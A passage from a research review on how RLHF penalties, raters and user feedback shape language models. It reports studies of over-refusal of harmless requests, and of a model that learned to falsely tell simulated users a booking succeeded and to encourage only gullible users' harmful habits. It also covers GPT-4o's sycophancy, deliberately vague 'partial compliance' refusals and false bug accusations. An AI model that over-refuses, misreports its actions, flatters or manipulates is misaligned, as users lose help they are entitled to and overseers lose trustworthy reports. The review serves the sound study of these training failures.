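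They repeated the runs without the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. So penalties for errors on hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones. The limit on drift from the reference model should have prevented this, but both its effect and that of the reward weaken as the probability of answering approaches zero. The policy can then stay far from the optimum in the formula. A larger model did recover, after more than 6,000 steps.

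Che and colleagues showed that a model can refuse questions it could answer almost perfectly, even when the penalty for each error is exactly what the developer intended. But their models had to choose between answering and refusing with their first word, and the researchers built the mixture of questions to meet the conditions for a collapse, so we can't tell how often ordinary training goes wrong in the same way.

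### Refusals in released models

Some recent models refuse many harmless requests on sensitive subjects. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on 12 harmless biology prompts, five times each. Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 91.7 percent of these trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41.7 percent. Twelve prompts are too few for a precise estimate, but Opus's rate is clearly high. A very low refusal rate isn't necessarily better. Mistral Large 3 refused once in 180 trials, most of which used prompts outside the harmless category.

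*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models trained with correct safety labels may still refuse harmless requests, so a high refusal rate doesn't prove that anyone set the penalty too high. One reason is that harmless requests can resemble harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that the closer a harmless request's meaning was to phrases the models had learned to associate with refusal, the more likely they were to refuse it. Similarly, the shop's honest replies lost points for offering a discount.

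Sometimes a separate filter refuses a prompt before the trained model sees it. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter stopped 794 of 7,664 prompts before they reached Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 790. The filter blocked 517 prompts that had been labelled harmless in earlier tests. About half of the refusals are therefore not evidence of what the model learned from its reward.

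A grader can still encourage refusals by accident. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes an AI judge that compared four replies to a harmless request. The judge ranked first the reply that used the files available to the model. Despite instructions to favour helpful answers in borderline cases, it ranked a refusal second, ahead of two replies that ignored the files. This is a single example, but a policy trained on many such rankings would learn to refuse rather than risk a mediocre answer.

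### Training that reduces refusals

Developers can also penalize unnecessary refusals. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that a model became much more conservative when it was not penalized for declining questions it could have answered. Adding a penalty restored many of the answers, and 1 point worked better than half a point. A model can also hedge instead of refusing outright, so *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) used an AI judge to grade responses from 1, a direct answer, to 5, which included scolding the user or refusing even safe parts of a request.

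*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* added harmless training requests that closely resembled the ones the model had learned to refuse. This substantially reduced needless refusals, and the model kept a strong defence against attempts to trick it into harmful answers. The researchers detected refusals by keyword, which could have missed polite evasions, so the true reduction may be smaller.

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI changed the reward itself by multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A seriously dangerous answer gets 0, a slightly unsafe one loses part of its reward, and a safe one gets more the more it helps. A curt refusal therefore gets little, but a refusal that offers a safe alternative can score well.

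The researchers compared this with ordinary refusal training, using two models that differed only in their safety training. People without access to OpenAI's policy judged both models' answers to questions about illegal activities, including innocent questions. They rated 90 percent of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30 percent. Part of the improvement must come from the reward for useful alternatives, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a milder penalty.

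A model can refuse fewer harmless requests without giving more harmful answers. Anthropic reports that its Claude model Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests, with one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models. It also reports that, in tests on cybersecurity and coding, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Because users dislike refusals, their ratings could push a released model back towards answering.

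### Answers that convince without being right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of training that uses a reward model. Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each story answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

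After training, approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two versions of the story task and by 14.3 points in programming, but correctness barely improved. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct also rose, from 41.0 to 65.1 percent in one version of the story task and from 29.6 to 47.9 percent in programming.

These results are less convincing than they look. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* re-examined the code and found that the reward model for the story task never saw the story. Training also cut the stories so short that the remaining text wasn't enough to answer 86 to 88 percent of the questions. In one version of the task, the critics fixed both problems, switched to a newer model and prompted it to reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they restored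 both problems but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result, though the critics didn't test which of the other changes made the difference.

The critics didn't repeat the human evaluation, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. Wen's experiment is therefore poor evidence about careful training, in which a developer would make sure the model sees the story. It is better evidence about graders that can't check the facts, such as the shop's reward model, which scores replies without seeing the return policy.

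Later evidence is mixed on whether training on preferences makes the problem worse. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF made two Llama models more indifferent to the truth. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) measured how much models changed people's attitudes. Training on examples of persuasive text increased the effect by 0.30 standard deviations, but further training on preferences had no detectable additional effect (p = 0.935). A model can become more persuasive without becoming more misleading, so the two results don't directly conflict.

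Training can reward a model for making a false claim even if the model doesn't know the claim is false. Wei and colleagues asked their prosecutor models whether claims the models had made up were true. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising the same fabrications. But when the researchers trained the models to spot false claims almost perfectly, the models still used about as many forbidden strategies as before.

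In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) varied the reward for an unchecked claim. In one task, models judged whether a program had a bug. The verdict "correct" always earned b points, because nobody checked it. The verdict "buggy" earned r points, but only if the model supplied an input that made the program fail. If the model found such an input with probability p, an honest attempt on a buggy program earned p × r points on average.

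In this and similar tasks, no model ended up mostly bluffing in runs where an honest attempt initially earned more reward than a bluff. When an honest attempt earned much less than a bluff, models learned to bluff. But when it earned three times as much, the two programming models called about half of the working programs buggy. Too large a reward for finding faults can produce false accusations, just as too heavy a penalty for faults can produce refusals.

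None of these experiments compared a moderate penalty for an admitted lapse with an excessive one, so the claim that over-penalising leads to concealment rests on the calculation with penalties of 3 and 6 points. That result depends on how often raters catch a hidden lapse.

### When a severe penalty is right

Some harms justify a severe penalty even if it causes many refusals. If a wrong answer does 1,000 times as much harm as a right one does good, a model should answer only when it is more than 99.9 percent sure. A penalty that makes it refuse when it is less sure than that isn't excessive by the harm baseline.

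This argument is stronger when a model has many users. Suppose a model gives a million answers a day, and one in a thousand contains dangerous instructions. With β = 0.5, an extra penalty of 0.54 would reduce these from 1,000 a day to about 340, and an extra penalty of 2 would reduce them to about 18. A developer who can't undo the harm has good reason to prefer the larger penalty, even if it annoys some customers.

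Mohamadi and colleagues' results support this when errors are serious. When they rescored their puzzle models with 20 points deducted per error, the model trained without a penalty averaged −2.36 points per puzzle, and the one trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.559. Engineers have reached similar conclusions. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a model swung between needless refusals and unsafe answers when the reward gave safety and over-refusal about equal weight, and that giving safety much more weight became essential. Anthropic likewise chose a wider safety margin for the filters that block cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5.1, accepting that they would stop some harmless uses.

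But the best penalty in training may be lower than the actual harm from an error. In a comparison that deducted 20 points per error, the puzzle model trained with a penalty of 20 refused everything and scored 0, while the model trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.559. Mohamadi and colleagues attribute such mismatches to chance and imperfect training, so a better training method might remove this one.

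A severe penalty for grave harms also doesn't justify an equally severe one for small lapses. If raters give the lowest score to both the refund lie and instructions for a weapon, the reward model can't learn that the instructions are far worse. A severe penalty for dangerous details doesn't require a model to avoid the whole subject, either. On 620 biology prompts where a detailed answer could be dangerous or only seemed so, Yuan and colleagues' new model was as safe as the refusal-trained one and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

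## What do users' reactions feed back into deployed models?

Users of deployed models mostly reward friendly, complete answers and mark down refusals, even justified ones. Training on their reactions can therefore push a model in the opposite direction from training on ratings by people who punish lapses too harshly. There is good evidence that users dislike refusals, but little evidence that they mean bad ratings as moral punishment.

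User feedback forms a loop. A shop's agent answers customers, and a few of them react. The developer turns these reactions into a training signal and releases a changed model. Some customers like the new version less and stop using it, while others start, so the next reactions come from a different group of people.

The meaning of a reaction can be lost as soon as it is recorded. Suppose three customers press thumbs down, and the log records the same rating for each. One noticed that the agent lied about the 30-day limit and thinks it should be punished. Another is annoyed because the agent refused to answer a simple question. The third got a polite, correct reply about the wrong jacket and has no use for it.

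### Who reacts?

Very few users react. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on heart emoji, called Love reactions, from users of its Meta AI chatbot. Users could add a heart by holding a finger on a message, and did so for about 0.1 percent of messages. The hearts were concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and often came at the end of a pleasant chat. A user who only wants to know a return deadline will rarely send one.

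Meta chose hearts partly because people who gave them tended to come back. Users who gave hearts to a 10 percentage point larger share of messages on the first day had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same increase in thumbs up was associated with 5 percent higher odds, and the same increase in thumbs down with 7 percent lower odds. But people who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and stay longer, so these correlations don't show that earning more hearts makes people stay.

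### Why do users mark refusals down?

The largest set of votes on refusals comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and choose the better one or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, using a classifier that sorted about 88 percent of test responses correctly. Ordinary answers won 36 percent of the time. Technical refusals, such as those given because the model had no access to live data, won 16 percent of the time, and ethical refusals won 8 percent. When the other model gave an ordinary answer, technical refusals won 13 percent of the time and ethical refusals won 4 percent.

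Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do worse because they sound like a judgement of the user. Wording may well contribute, since *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that most models justify refusals on ethical grounds, which shifts the blame to the person who asked. A user who votes against such a reply could be reacting to the implied insult.

Pasch's figures give a reason to doubt that users' dislike of being lectured is the main cause. Responses that raised an ethical concern but still did the task won 38 percent of the time, slightly more than ordinary answers. If users mainly objected to the lecture, these responses should have done badly too. The comparison is imperfect, because these responses answered different prompts and may have been milder in tone, but it suggests that the missing answer matters more to users than the moral remark. Technical refusals may also have been compared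 with weaker answers. If neither model has live data, the other answer to a question about today's gold price is probably a guess.

People dislike refusals even when the refusals contain no moral judgement. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each evaluated 18 responses to general-knowledge questions. Some responses were correct, some were false, and in four of the five groups some were refusals. The refusals stated that the system was unable to answer, and some added that it had found too little or conflicting information. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least with refusals, although they recognised that the false answers were less accurate.

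An explanation made refusals more acceptable when they were rare, but not when they were frequent. Participants also rated the system's other answers as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. The questions came from a standard test, so a false answer probably had no consequences for participants. A customer who loses 60 dollars because of a false answer might come to prefer a refusal.

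In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure frustration and moral judgement separately. They showed 480 people neutral requests, such as one for classic jokes, and asked them to imagine either an innocent motive, such as compiling a light-hearted book, or a malicious one, such as turning the jokes against some group. Participants then saw a response, ranging from a flat refusal to a full answer, and rated their frustration and how ethically appropriate the response was, among other things.

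Participants preferred the full answer whether the motive was innocent or malicious. The best predictor of both their frustration and their ethical judgement was whether the response matched their expectations, and the motive hardly mattered. So a user who feels blocked may also sincerely believe that the refusal was wrong, and asking whether they are annoyed or morally offended might not separate the two. However, participants were only pretending to have bad intentions, and the researchers had screened every response for harmful content, so preferring the full answer doesn't show that participants approved of harm.

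Users reacted least negatively to the kind of refusal that Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance, a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague, with no sign that anything is missing. It cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal, and Zheng and colleagues recommend it. A developer who trained on such ratings could teach a model to hide its refusals. For the shop's customers, a vague reply about returns would be worse than a plain "I can't discuss that", because they wouldn't know to ask somebody else.

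### Do refused users leave?

Votes show which answer people prefer, but users can also react by leaving the conversation. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how often refusals lead them to leave. Because a model's output is partly random, the model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical prompt in another. Kireyev used two large public collections of conversations to compare how often users sent another message in the two cases.

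The estimates were precise for 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, refusals had no detectable effect. The largest drop was 17.4 points, for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, compared with 13.4 for the November 2023 version and 9.8 for the January 2024 version. The models are all older, and many users of the two sites were enthusiasts or testers, so the effect could be quite different in a shop's chat window today.

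For one model, Koala-13b, users continued 21 points less often after a refusal, but Kireyev's adjustment for the content of prompts shrank the gap to about 3 points, which could have been chance. People who send risky prompts are less likely to continue the conversation, however the model responds, so an operator who only counted departures after refusals could badly overestimate the harm from refusing. This problem affects Arena votes less because both models respond to the same prompt.

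A user's motive for leaving or staying is also hard to infer. Leaving is costly punishment if a user gives up a useful service to hurt the company, but not if they leave because they found the service useless. Staying doesn't mean that they were satisfied. In one set of conversations with GPT-3.5, users seemed to continue more often after a refusal, though the estimate was very uncertain. Of the follow-ups to refusals, 41 percent were empty messages, which made the model try again. Of those with text, 78 percent repeated or escalated the refused request.

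### Training on hearts

When a developer trains on users' reactions, a response can be penalised for getting no reaction, even if it angered no one. The data for Meta's reward model labelled every message with a heart as 1 and every message without one as 0. A correct refusal that nobody minded but nobody hearted therefore got the same label as an insulting answer. Han and colleagues found that the reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals because users rarely react to them with hearts.

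They tried to remove such examples with a small safety classifier, but this barely reduced the bias. In the end they left most of the data unchanged, including adversarial examples, and relied on a separate safety reward model to counteract the bias. A third reward model scored helpfulness.

The researchers trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight Love reactions (hearts) had. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users. Compared with the version that ignored hearts, the one with a moderate weight received 9.7 percent more hearts and the one with a heavy weight received 28 percent more. Only 0.1 percent of messages received a heart at the starting rate, so the larger increase means about 280 extra hearts per million messages.

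The heavy weight also lowered the model's helpfulness score by 16 percent, compared with 4 percent for the moderate weight. Safety scores fell by similar amounts under both weights. The paper's introduction says the model maintained its helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with these results. The scores came from reward models, so they don't measure how much worse the answers were for users, but they show that the objectives conflicted. Han and colleagues found that hearts were generally related positively to helpfulness and negatively to safety.

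The model's replies became more cheerful, and it said goodbye more often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. When hearts were weighted heavily, the share of the model's messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent to 2.8 percent. In some conversations the model said goodbye in every message. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. An agent with this habit might say a warm goodbye to a customer before asking when they bought the jacket.

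### Why another Meta team didn't optimise for thumbs

A second team at Meta judged such signals unsuitable for direct optimisation. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation, add a heart, press thumbs up or thumbs down, or write a comment.

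They found four problems with these signals, and each could affect the shop's agent:

- Users often don't rate a clarifying question but give a thumbs up to the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs learns to answer at length instead of asking.
- Thumbs up tend to come at the end of a chat, where people and models exchange compliments, so flattery scores well.
- The ratio of good to bad ratings differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can therefore score the kind of conversation and ignore the quality of the answer.
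- Reward models rely too much on the mood of earlier messages. If a customer is already furious about a late parcel, a perfect answer about returns may get a low score.

The last problem is like punishing the agent for something the shop did, but the reward model can repeat the mistake in conversations where nobody is angry at the agent.

Nie and colleagues also cite the failure of their twelfth version. On prompts from users, a reward model scored its answers higher than the previous version's in 70.7 percent of cases, but a similar measure on internal prompts gave only 43.7 percent. Time or activity per engaged user, which they call engagement depth, fell by 2.9 percent. They had optimised this version too hard against a reward model of people's preferences, so its failure is only indirect evidence against training on thumbs ratings.

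The team used trained annotators' preferences as the main reward. They used predicted thumbs up and predicted continuation only to help select good answers as training examples. They also experimented with models of thumbs down and written comments but didn't use them in training, so customers' displeasure didn't directly affect the reward.

The team still reduced needless refusals on users' prompts from more than 20 percent to less than 5 percent over the 15 versions, as measured by an AI judge. Annotators had checked for false refusals throughout, so the drop is better evidence of what a developer can achieve by asking for fewer refusals than of what thumbs ratings do by themselves. Predicting whether users will continue has a different weakness, because users who keep resending a refused request, like Kireyev's retrying users, can look engaged.

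### The GPT-4o episode

The best-known case of user feedback contributing to a bad release is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

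The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Most of the company's tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

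Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so the episode doesn't show how much of the damage came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Users hadn't asked for flattery, but training can produce it by removing disagreement if people press thumbs down when a model disagrees with them, for instance when the agent correctly says that the 30-day limit has passed.

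### Lies that customers can't see

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had seen something similar in simulations a few months earlier. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained a small model on ratings from users played by other AI models. In one task, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed. The simulated users couldn't see the failed attempt, and they tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it.

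The model learned to say the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the customer out of the trip, or carried on as if it had never tried to book. The refund agent's customer can't see the log either. In their ratings, the simulated users punished an honest admission of an error and rewarded a real moral lapse, so they under-penalised the lie by any of the three baselines.

In another task, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use. Only 2 percent rewarded the model for giving it, but the model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. The researchers had written signs of gullibility into the users' background information, which probably made them easier to identify than real people. Using an AI judge to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped in some cases, but in others the model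 learned subtler manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the study shows that such training can go wrong in this way but not how often it does.

### Complaints in words

A written complaint contains much more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked two models to improve answers that users had complained about in real conversations. The larger model resolved the issue in 89 percent of cases when given the complaint and 70 percent without it. The smaller model's rate rose from 26 to 53 percent with the complaint.

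These figures measure whether the new answer dealt with the complaint, which doesn't always make the answer better. If a customer objects to the 30-day limit, an agent can deal with the complaint by inventing a longer one. When human annotators checked the AI judge on real conversations, they also agreed with it only slightly more often than chance would predict. The results are more reliable for answers in which the researchers had deliberately inserted errors. For those answers, complaints raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3 to 95.6 percent and the smaller one's from 42.7 to 77.9 percent.

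Only 47.9 percent of the complaints from real conversations seemed relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan is expressing a personal need, and a model trained on this complaint would give everyone vegan recipes. The researchers sorted negative feedback into repeated requests, corrections, statements that something was wrong, and requests for clarification. None of these categories records whether the user felt wronged, so "you lied to me" and "wrong date" could end up in the same group.

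AI judges can then fail to favor answers that a complaint improved. When only the answer written with the complaint fixed the problem, a strong judge preferred it in only 34 percent of cases for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller one. A developer who relied on this judge might wrongly conclude that complaints are useless.

### Abuse and organised ratings

Some users give misleading feedback on purpose. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as "occasionally adversarial" but give no figures. Williams and colleagues list deliberate attempts to encourage harmful behaviour among the reasons feedback can be unreliable.

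Such attempts wouldn't need many people when honest reactions are rare. In Meta's test, about 1,000 messages in a million received a heart. If a group added 280 more, the increase would look as large as the one from the heaviest training. Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 chats a day and normally gets 20 thumbs down. Forty members of an angry forum could triple that number in an afternoon, whether they were protesting against a lie, the shop's prices or AI in general. These calculations don't show how often this happens.

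Insults and pressure in the chat itself are a different kind of signal. In Kireyev's GPT-3.5 conversations, users tried tricks to get around the model's safeguards in 17.3 percent of their non-empty messages after a refusal, compared with 4.6 percent after an answer. A user who swears at the model may be expressing moral anger or testing whether swearing will make it comply. If the developer treats the hostility as proof of a bad answer, training will penalize the model for refusing the people it is most important to refuse.

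### Who is left to complain?

Changing a model also changes who uses it. *User preferences for large language model refusals* models how refusals affect which LLMs people choose and what they ask them, using votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). It finds that proprietary models refuse more than open-source ones but still have larger market shares because their answers are better. Users apparently tolerate some refusals in exchange for quality.

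Complaints can fall because unhappy users leave, even if the agent hasn't improved. Suppose half of 1,000 customers hate refusals and half barely mind them. Each refusal permanently drives away 17 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second. After ten refusals, about 78 of the first group and 369 of the second remain. The share of customers who hate refusals has fallen from 50 to 17 percent, and complaints per customer have probably fallen too, although nobody has changed their mind and the agent refuses as often as before. The departure rates of 3 and 17 percent match the ends of Kireyev's range, but that study measured whether people continued a conversation, not whether they left for good.

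The opposite can happen with a model trained to please. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where they were already most common. If those users stay longer and others leave, the next reward model will learn even more from them. A second round of training would then make the model warmer still, without any user wanting that.

Preferences seem to shift between rounds. Nie and colleagues' reward model from September 2024 matched annotators' choices on 72.5 percent of that round's pairs but on only 57.2 percent of pairs from the following round. Guessing would match 50 percent. Training on prompts from users of the latest version also increased engagement depth by 10.6 percent compared with training on older prompts. New users are only one possible reason, because the model's answers, the characters and the kinds of request changed as well.

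People may also give an AI bad ratings because of what another AI did, since one AI's misconduct can lower their opinion of others. A customer whose bank's chatbot has just lied to them might be quicker to press thumbs down on a shop's agent, and the shop would have no way to see why.

### Do users and raters pull in opposite directions?

In the games, victims punished more than observers did, which suggests that customers would be harsher than raters. But none of these product studies had users and raters judge the same lie, and most of the visible penalties were for refusals. The table therefore uses separate evidence about each group to show their likely reactions to five replies by the shop's agent.

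| Agent's reply | Rater who over-penalises lapses | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| A lie that the customer notices | Very low score | Probably thumbs down |
| A lie that only the log reveals | Very low score, if the rater reads the log | Often satisfied |
| A needless refusal to discuss returns | Better score than for a lie | Annoyed or silent |
| A justified refusal to give out another customer's address | Good score | Annoyed or silent |
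| A true but unwelcome answer | Good score | Possibly thumbs down |

User feedback clearly corrects the rater's excess only when a refusal is needless. It also discourages justified refusals and true but unwelcome answers, and it can reward a lie the user doesn't notice.

The two biases could even cancel out in the overall refusal rate, so a dashboard that showed only that rate would hide the model's errors. Suppose a model gets 100 requests and should refuse 10 of them. Training on harsh ratings leads it to refuse 25, including all 10 harmful requests and 15 harmless ones. User feedback then brings the total back down to 10. If it reduces both kinds of refusal in equal proportion, the model now refuses only 4 of the harmful requests and still refuses 6 harmless ones.

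The real outcome would probably be less bad for the most dangerous requests, because Pasch found that users were more forgiving of refusals when a prompt was clearly sensitive, such as one about illegal activity. They were also more forgiving of longer refusals that engaged with the request. But many requests that a model should refuse look innocent, like the one for another customer's address, and users who don't see the danger have no reason to forgive the refusal.

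AI graders seem to judge refusals more as raters do than as users do. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that AI judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than users did, but found no such difference for technical refusals. Several of the reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested gave flat refusals their highest scores when the motive was malicious, and often scored partial compliance, the kind of refusal users disliked least, below every other kind. A developer who combines such graders with thumbs data is therefore training on two signals that conflict on refusals.

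The developer decides how much weight each signal gets. Meta's heavy setting gave hearts a weight of 0.3, helpfulness 0.7 and safety 0.3. The moderate setting gave hearts 0.1. Han and colleagues preferred the moderate version, which gained about a third as many extra hearts as the heavy one and lost only a quarter as much helpfulness. But its safety score fell about as far, even though hearts had a third of the weight.

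## How can over-penalising be measured and corrected?

Researchers could measure over-penalising by showing raters the same answers, with and without a lapse, labelled as the work of either a person or an AI. They have tried parts of this experiment, but apparently nobody has run all of it on the kind of answers that raters score. Developers can already correct an excessive penalty in several ways, most directly by scoring lapses separately and setting their weight by hand. This only works for lapses that somebody thought to score.

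### The same lie from a clerk and an agent

Raters in this experiment compare the two replies from the earlier example, the detailed one with the false claim about the manager and the one that gives only the deadline. The researchers tell some raters that shop clerks wrote both replies and tell the others that AI agents did. For half of each group, the researchers delete the false claim. Half the raters get written guidelines, and the rest use their own judgement, as 3,603 people in five countries did for the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). Everyone picks the better reply and then scores both from 1 to 7.

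Suppose the false claim lowers the agent's average score from 6 to 2 and the clerk's from 6.5 to 4. The penalties are 4 and 2.5 points, so raters over-penalise the agent by 1.5 points compared with the human clerk. The half-point gap between the honest replies reflects a general dislike of AI and isn't part of the 1.5 points. Each rater should see only one label, and the researchers should ask at the end whether raters believed it.

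The guidelines can serve as a baseline only if they specify how many points to deduct. If they set a one-point deduction for a harmless false claim, raters who deduct four points over-penalise it by three. The group without guidelines can't provide this baseline, but comparing its ratings with those of the group that has them shows whether written instructions restrain raters at all.

Harm is harder to convert into points. One solution is to compare a lie with an innocent mistake that costs the customer the same amount. For example, the agent might tell a lie that costs the customer 5 dollars, or misread a form and send the wrong shipping label, which also costs 5 dollars. If raters deduct one point for the mistake and three for the lie, they penalise the lie by two points more than the harm warrants. People who think lying is wrong beyond the harm it causes have a reason to reject harm as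 the baseline, but that doesn't make the measurement wrong.

Finally, some raters receive a one-dollar bonus and can spend part of it to reduce the shop's payment for taking part. The shop has to be the target whether the rater dealt with a clerk or an agent, because an agent has no money to lose. Raters also need this option after honest replies, as a baseline. If those who pay to punish also give the lowest scores, harsh scores probably express some wish to punish. Comparing raters with and without the option would show whether having another way to express anger makes their scores milder.

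| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Points that agents and clerks lose for the same lie | Human baseline |
| Points that agents lose and points that the guidelines prescribe | Guidelines baseline |
| Points lost for a lie and for an equally costly mistake | Harm baseline |
| Scores from raters with and without guidelines | Whether guidelines restrain raters |
| Money spent on punishment after a lie and after an honest reply | Whether raters want to punish |

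### How many judgments would it take?

Small differences require a large experiment. Suppose 50 percent of raters reject the lying reply when a clerk wrote it and 55 percent when an agent did. The usual formula for comparing two shares gives the number of judgments needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With shares of 0.50 and 0.55, each group needs about 1,560 independent judgments (n), or about 3,120 in total.

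Under the Bradley-Terry rule, that five-point shift corresponds to an increase in λ of only 0.2 per unit of lapse. Larger effects take far fewer judgments to detect. In the earlier example, where a punitive 30 percent of raters cut the lying reply's share from 62 to 49 percent, about 220 judgments per group would be enough.

A label might change how much raters value a detailed reply, whether or not the reply contains a lie. To rule this out, researchers have to check that the label has a larger effect when the reply contains the lie than when it doesn't. This test needs more data, about 3,140 judgments in each of four groups to detect a five-point difference between the two effects if the shares are near 50 percent.

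The required number of judgments also grows when each rater makes several, because 20 judgments from one strict rater resemble each other and contain less information than 20 from different raters. The number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgments per rater and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same rater. With 20 judgments per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so each group needs about 4,530 judgments from 227 raters.

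The analysis also has to allow for differences between participants and between conversations. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate five responses each, and used a statistical model that gives every participant and every conversation its own baseline. Using several conversations matters because an experiment with only one refund chat could at best show how people judge that chat.

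### Test questions for raters

A developer can look for harsh raters by mixing in calibration items, which are answers whose scores experts have already agreed on. If the agreed score for a harmless lie is 5 and a rater keeps giving it a 2, the developer can explain the guidelines again or stop using that rater's scores.

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) suggests flagging the raters at either extreme, such as the harshest and most lenient 2.5 percent. This rule would always flag somebody, even in a group without problems. It would also fail to detect that a whole group is too harsh, which can only be found by comparing the group's scores with the agreed scores.

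Agreement scores depend on whose judgments are compared. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that OpenAI once selected raters partly by how well they agreed with its own researchers. Selecting raters this way makes them more consistent, but it can't correct a penalty that the researchers set too high.

Agreement between raters can also hide a faulty scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate social media comments for signs of hate speech. The models agreed closely on whether a comment called for violence, but the five answer options for that question didn't work as an ordered scale. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be less likely to call a comment hateful, so developers can't assume that AI raters are a neutral standard for judging human ones.

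A rater who passes a calibration check in the morning may be harsh by the afternoon. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during a shift distort preference data. Spreading calibration items over the whole shift would detect some of these changes, unless raters learn to recognise the items.

### A separate λ for each rater

Instead of excluding harsh raters, a developer can estimate how harsh they are and correct for it. Exam boards have long used the many-facet Rasch model for this:

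log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ

The left side compares the chance that a rater gives a score of k with the chance that they give the next lower score. On the right, θ is the quality of the answer, δ is the strictness of the criterion, ρ (which has a different meaning here) is the severity of the rater, and τ is the difficulty of reaching score k. Raising a rater's ρ by 1 divides their odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores by about 2.7.

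Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied this statistical model to 6,312 ratings of news summaries by 15 trained OpenAI raters. The language model T5 had the highest average score. After correcting for each rater's severity and use of the scale, they found that two language models trained on human feedback ranked highest, ahead of T5 and human-written summaries. Some language models had apparently scored lower because they were assigned harsher raters.

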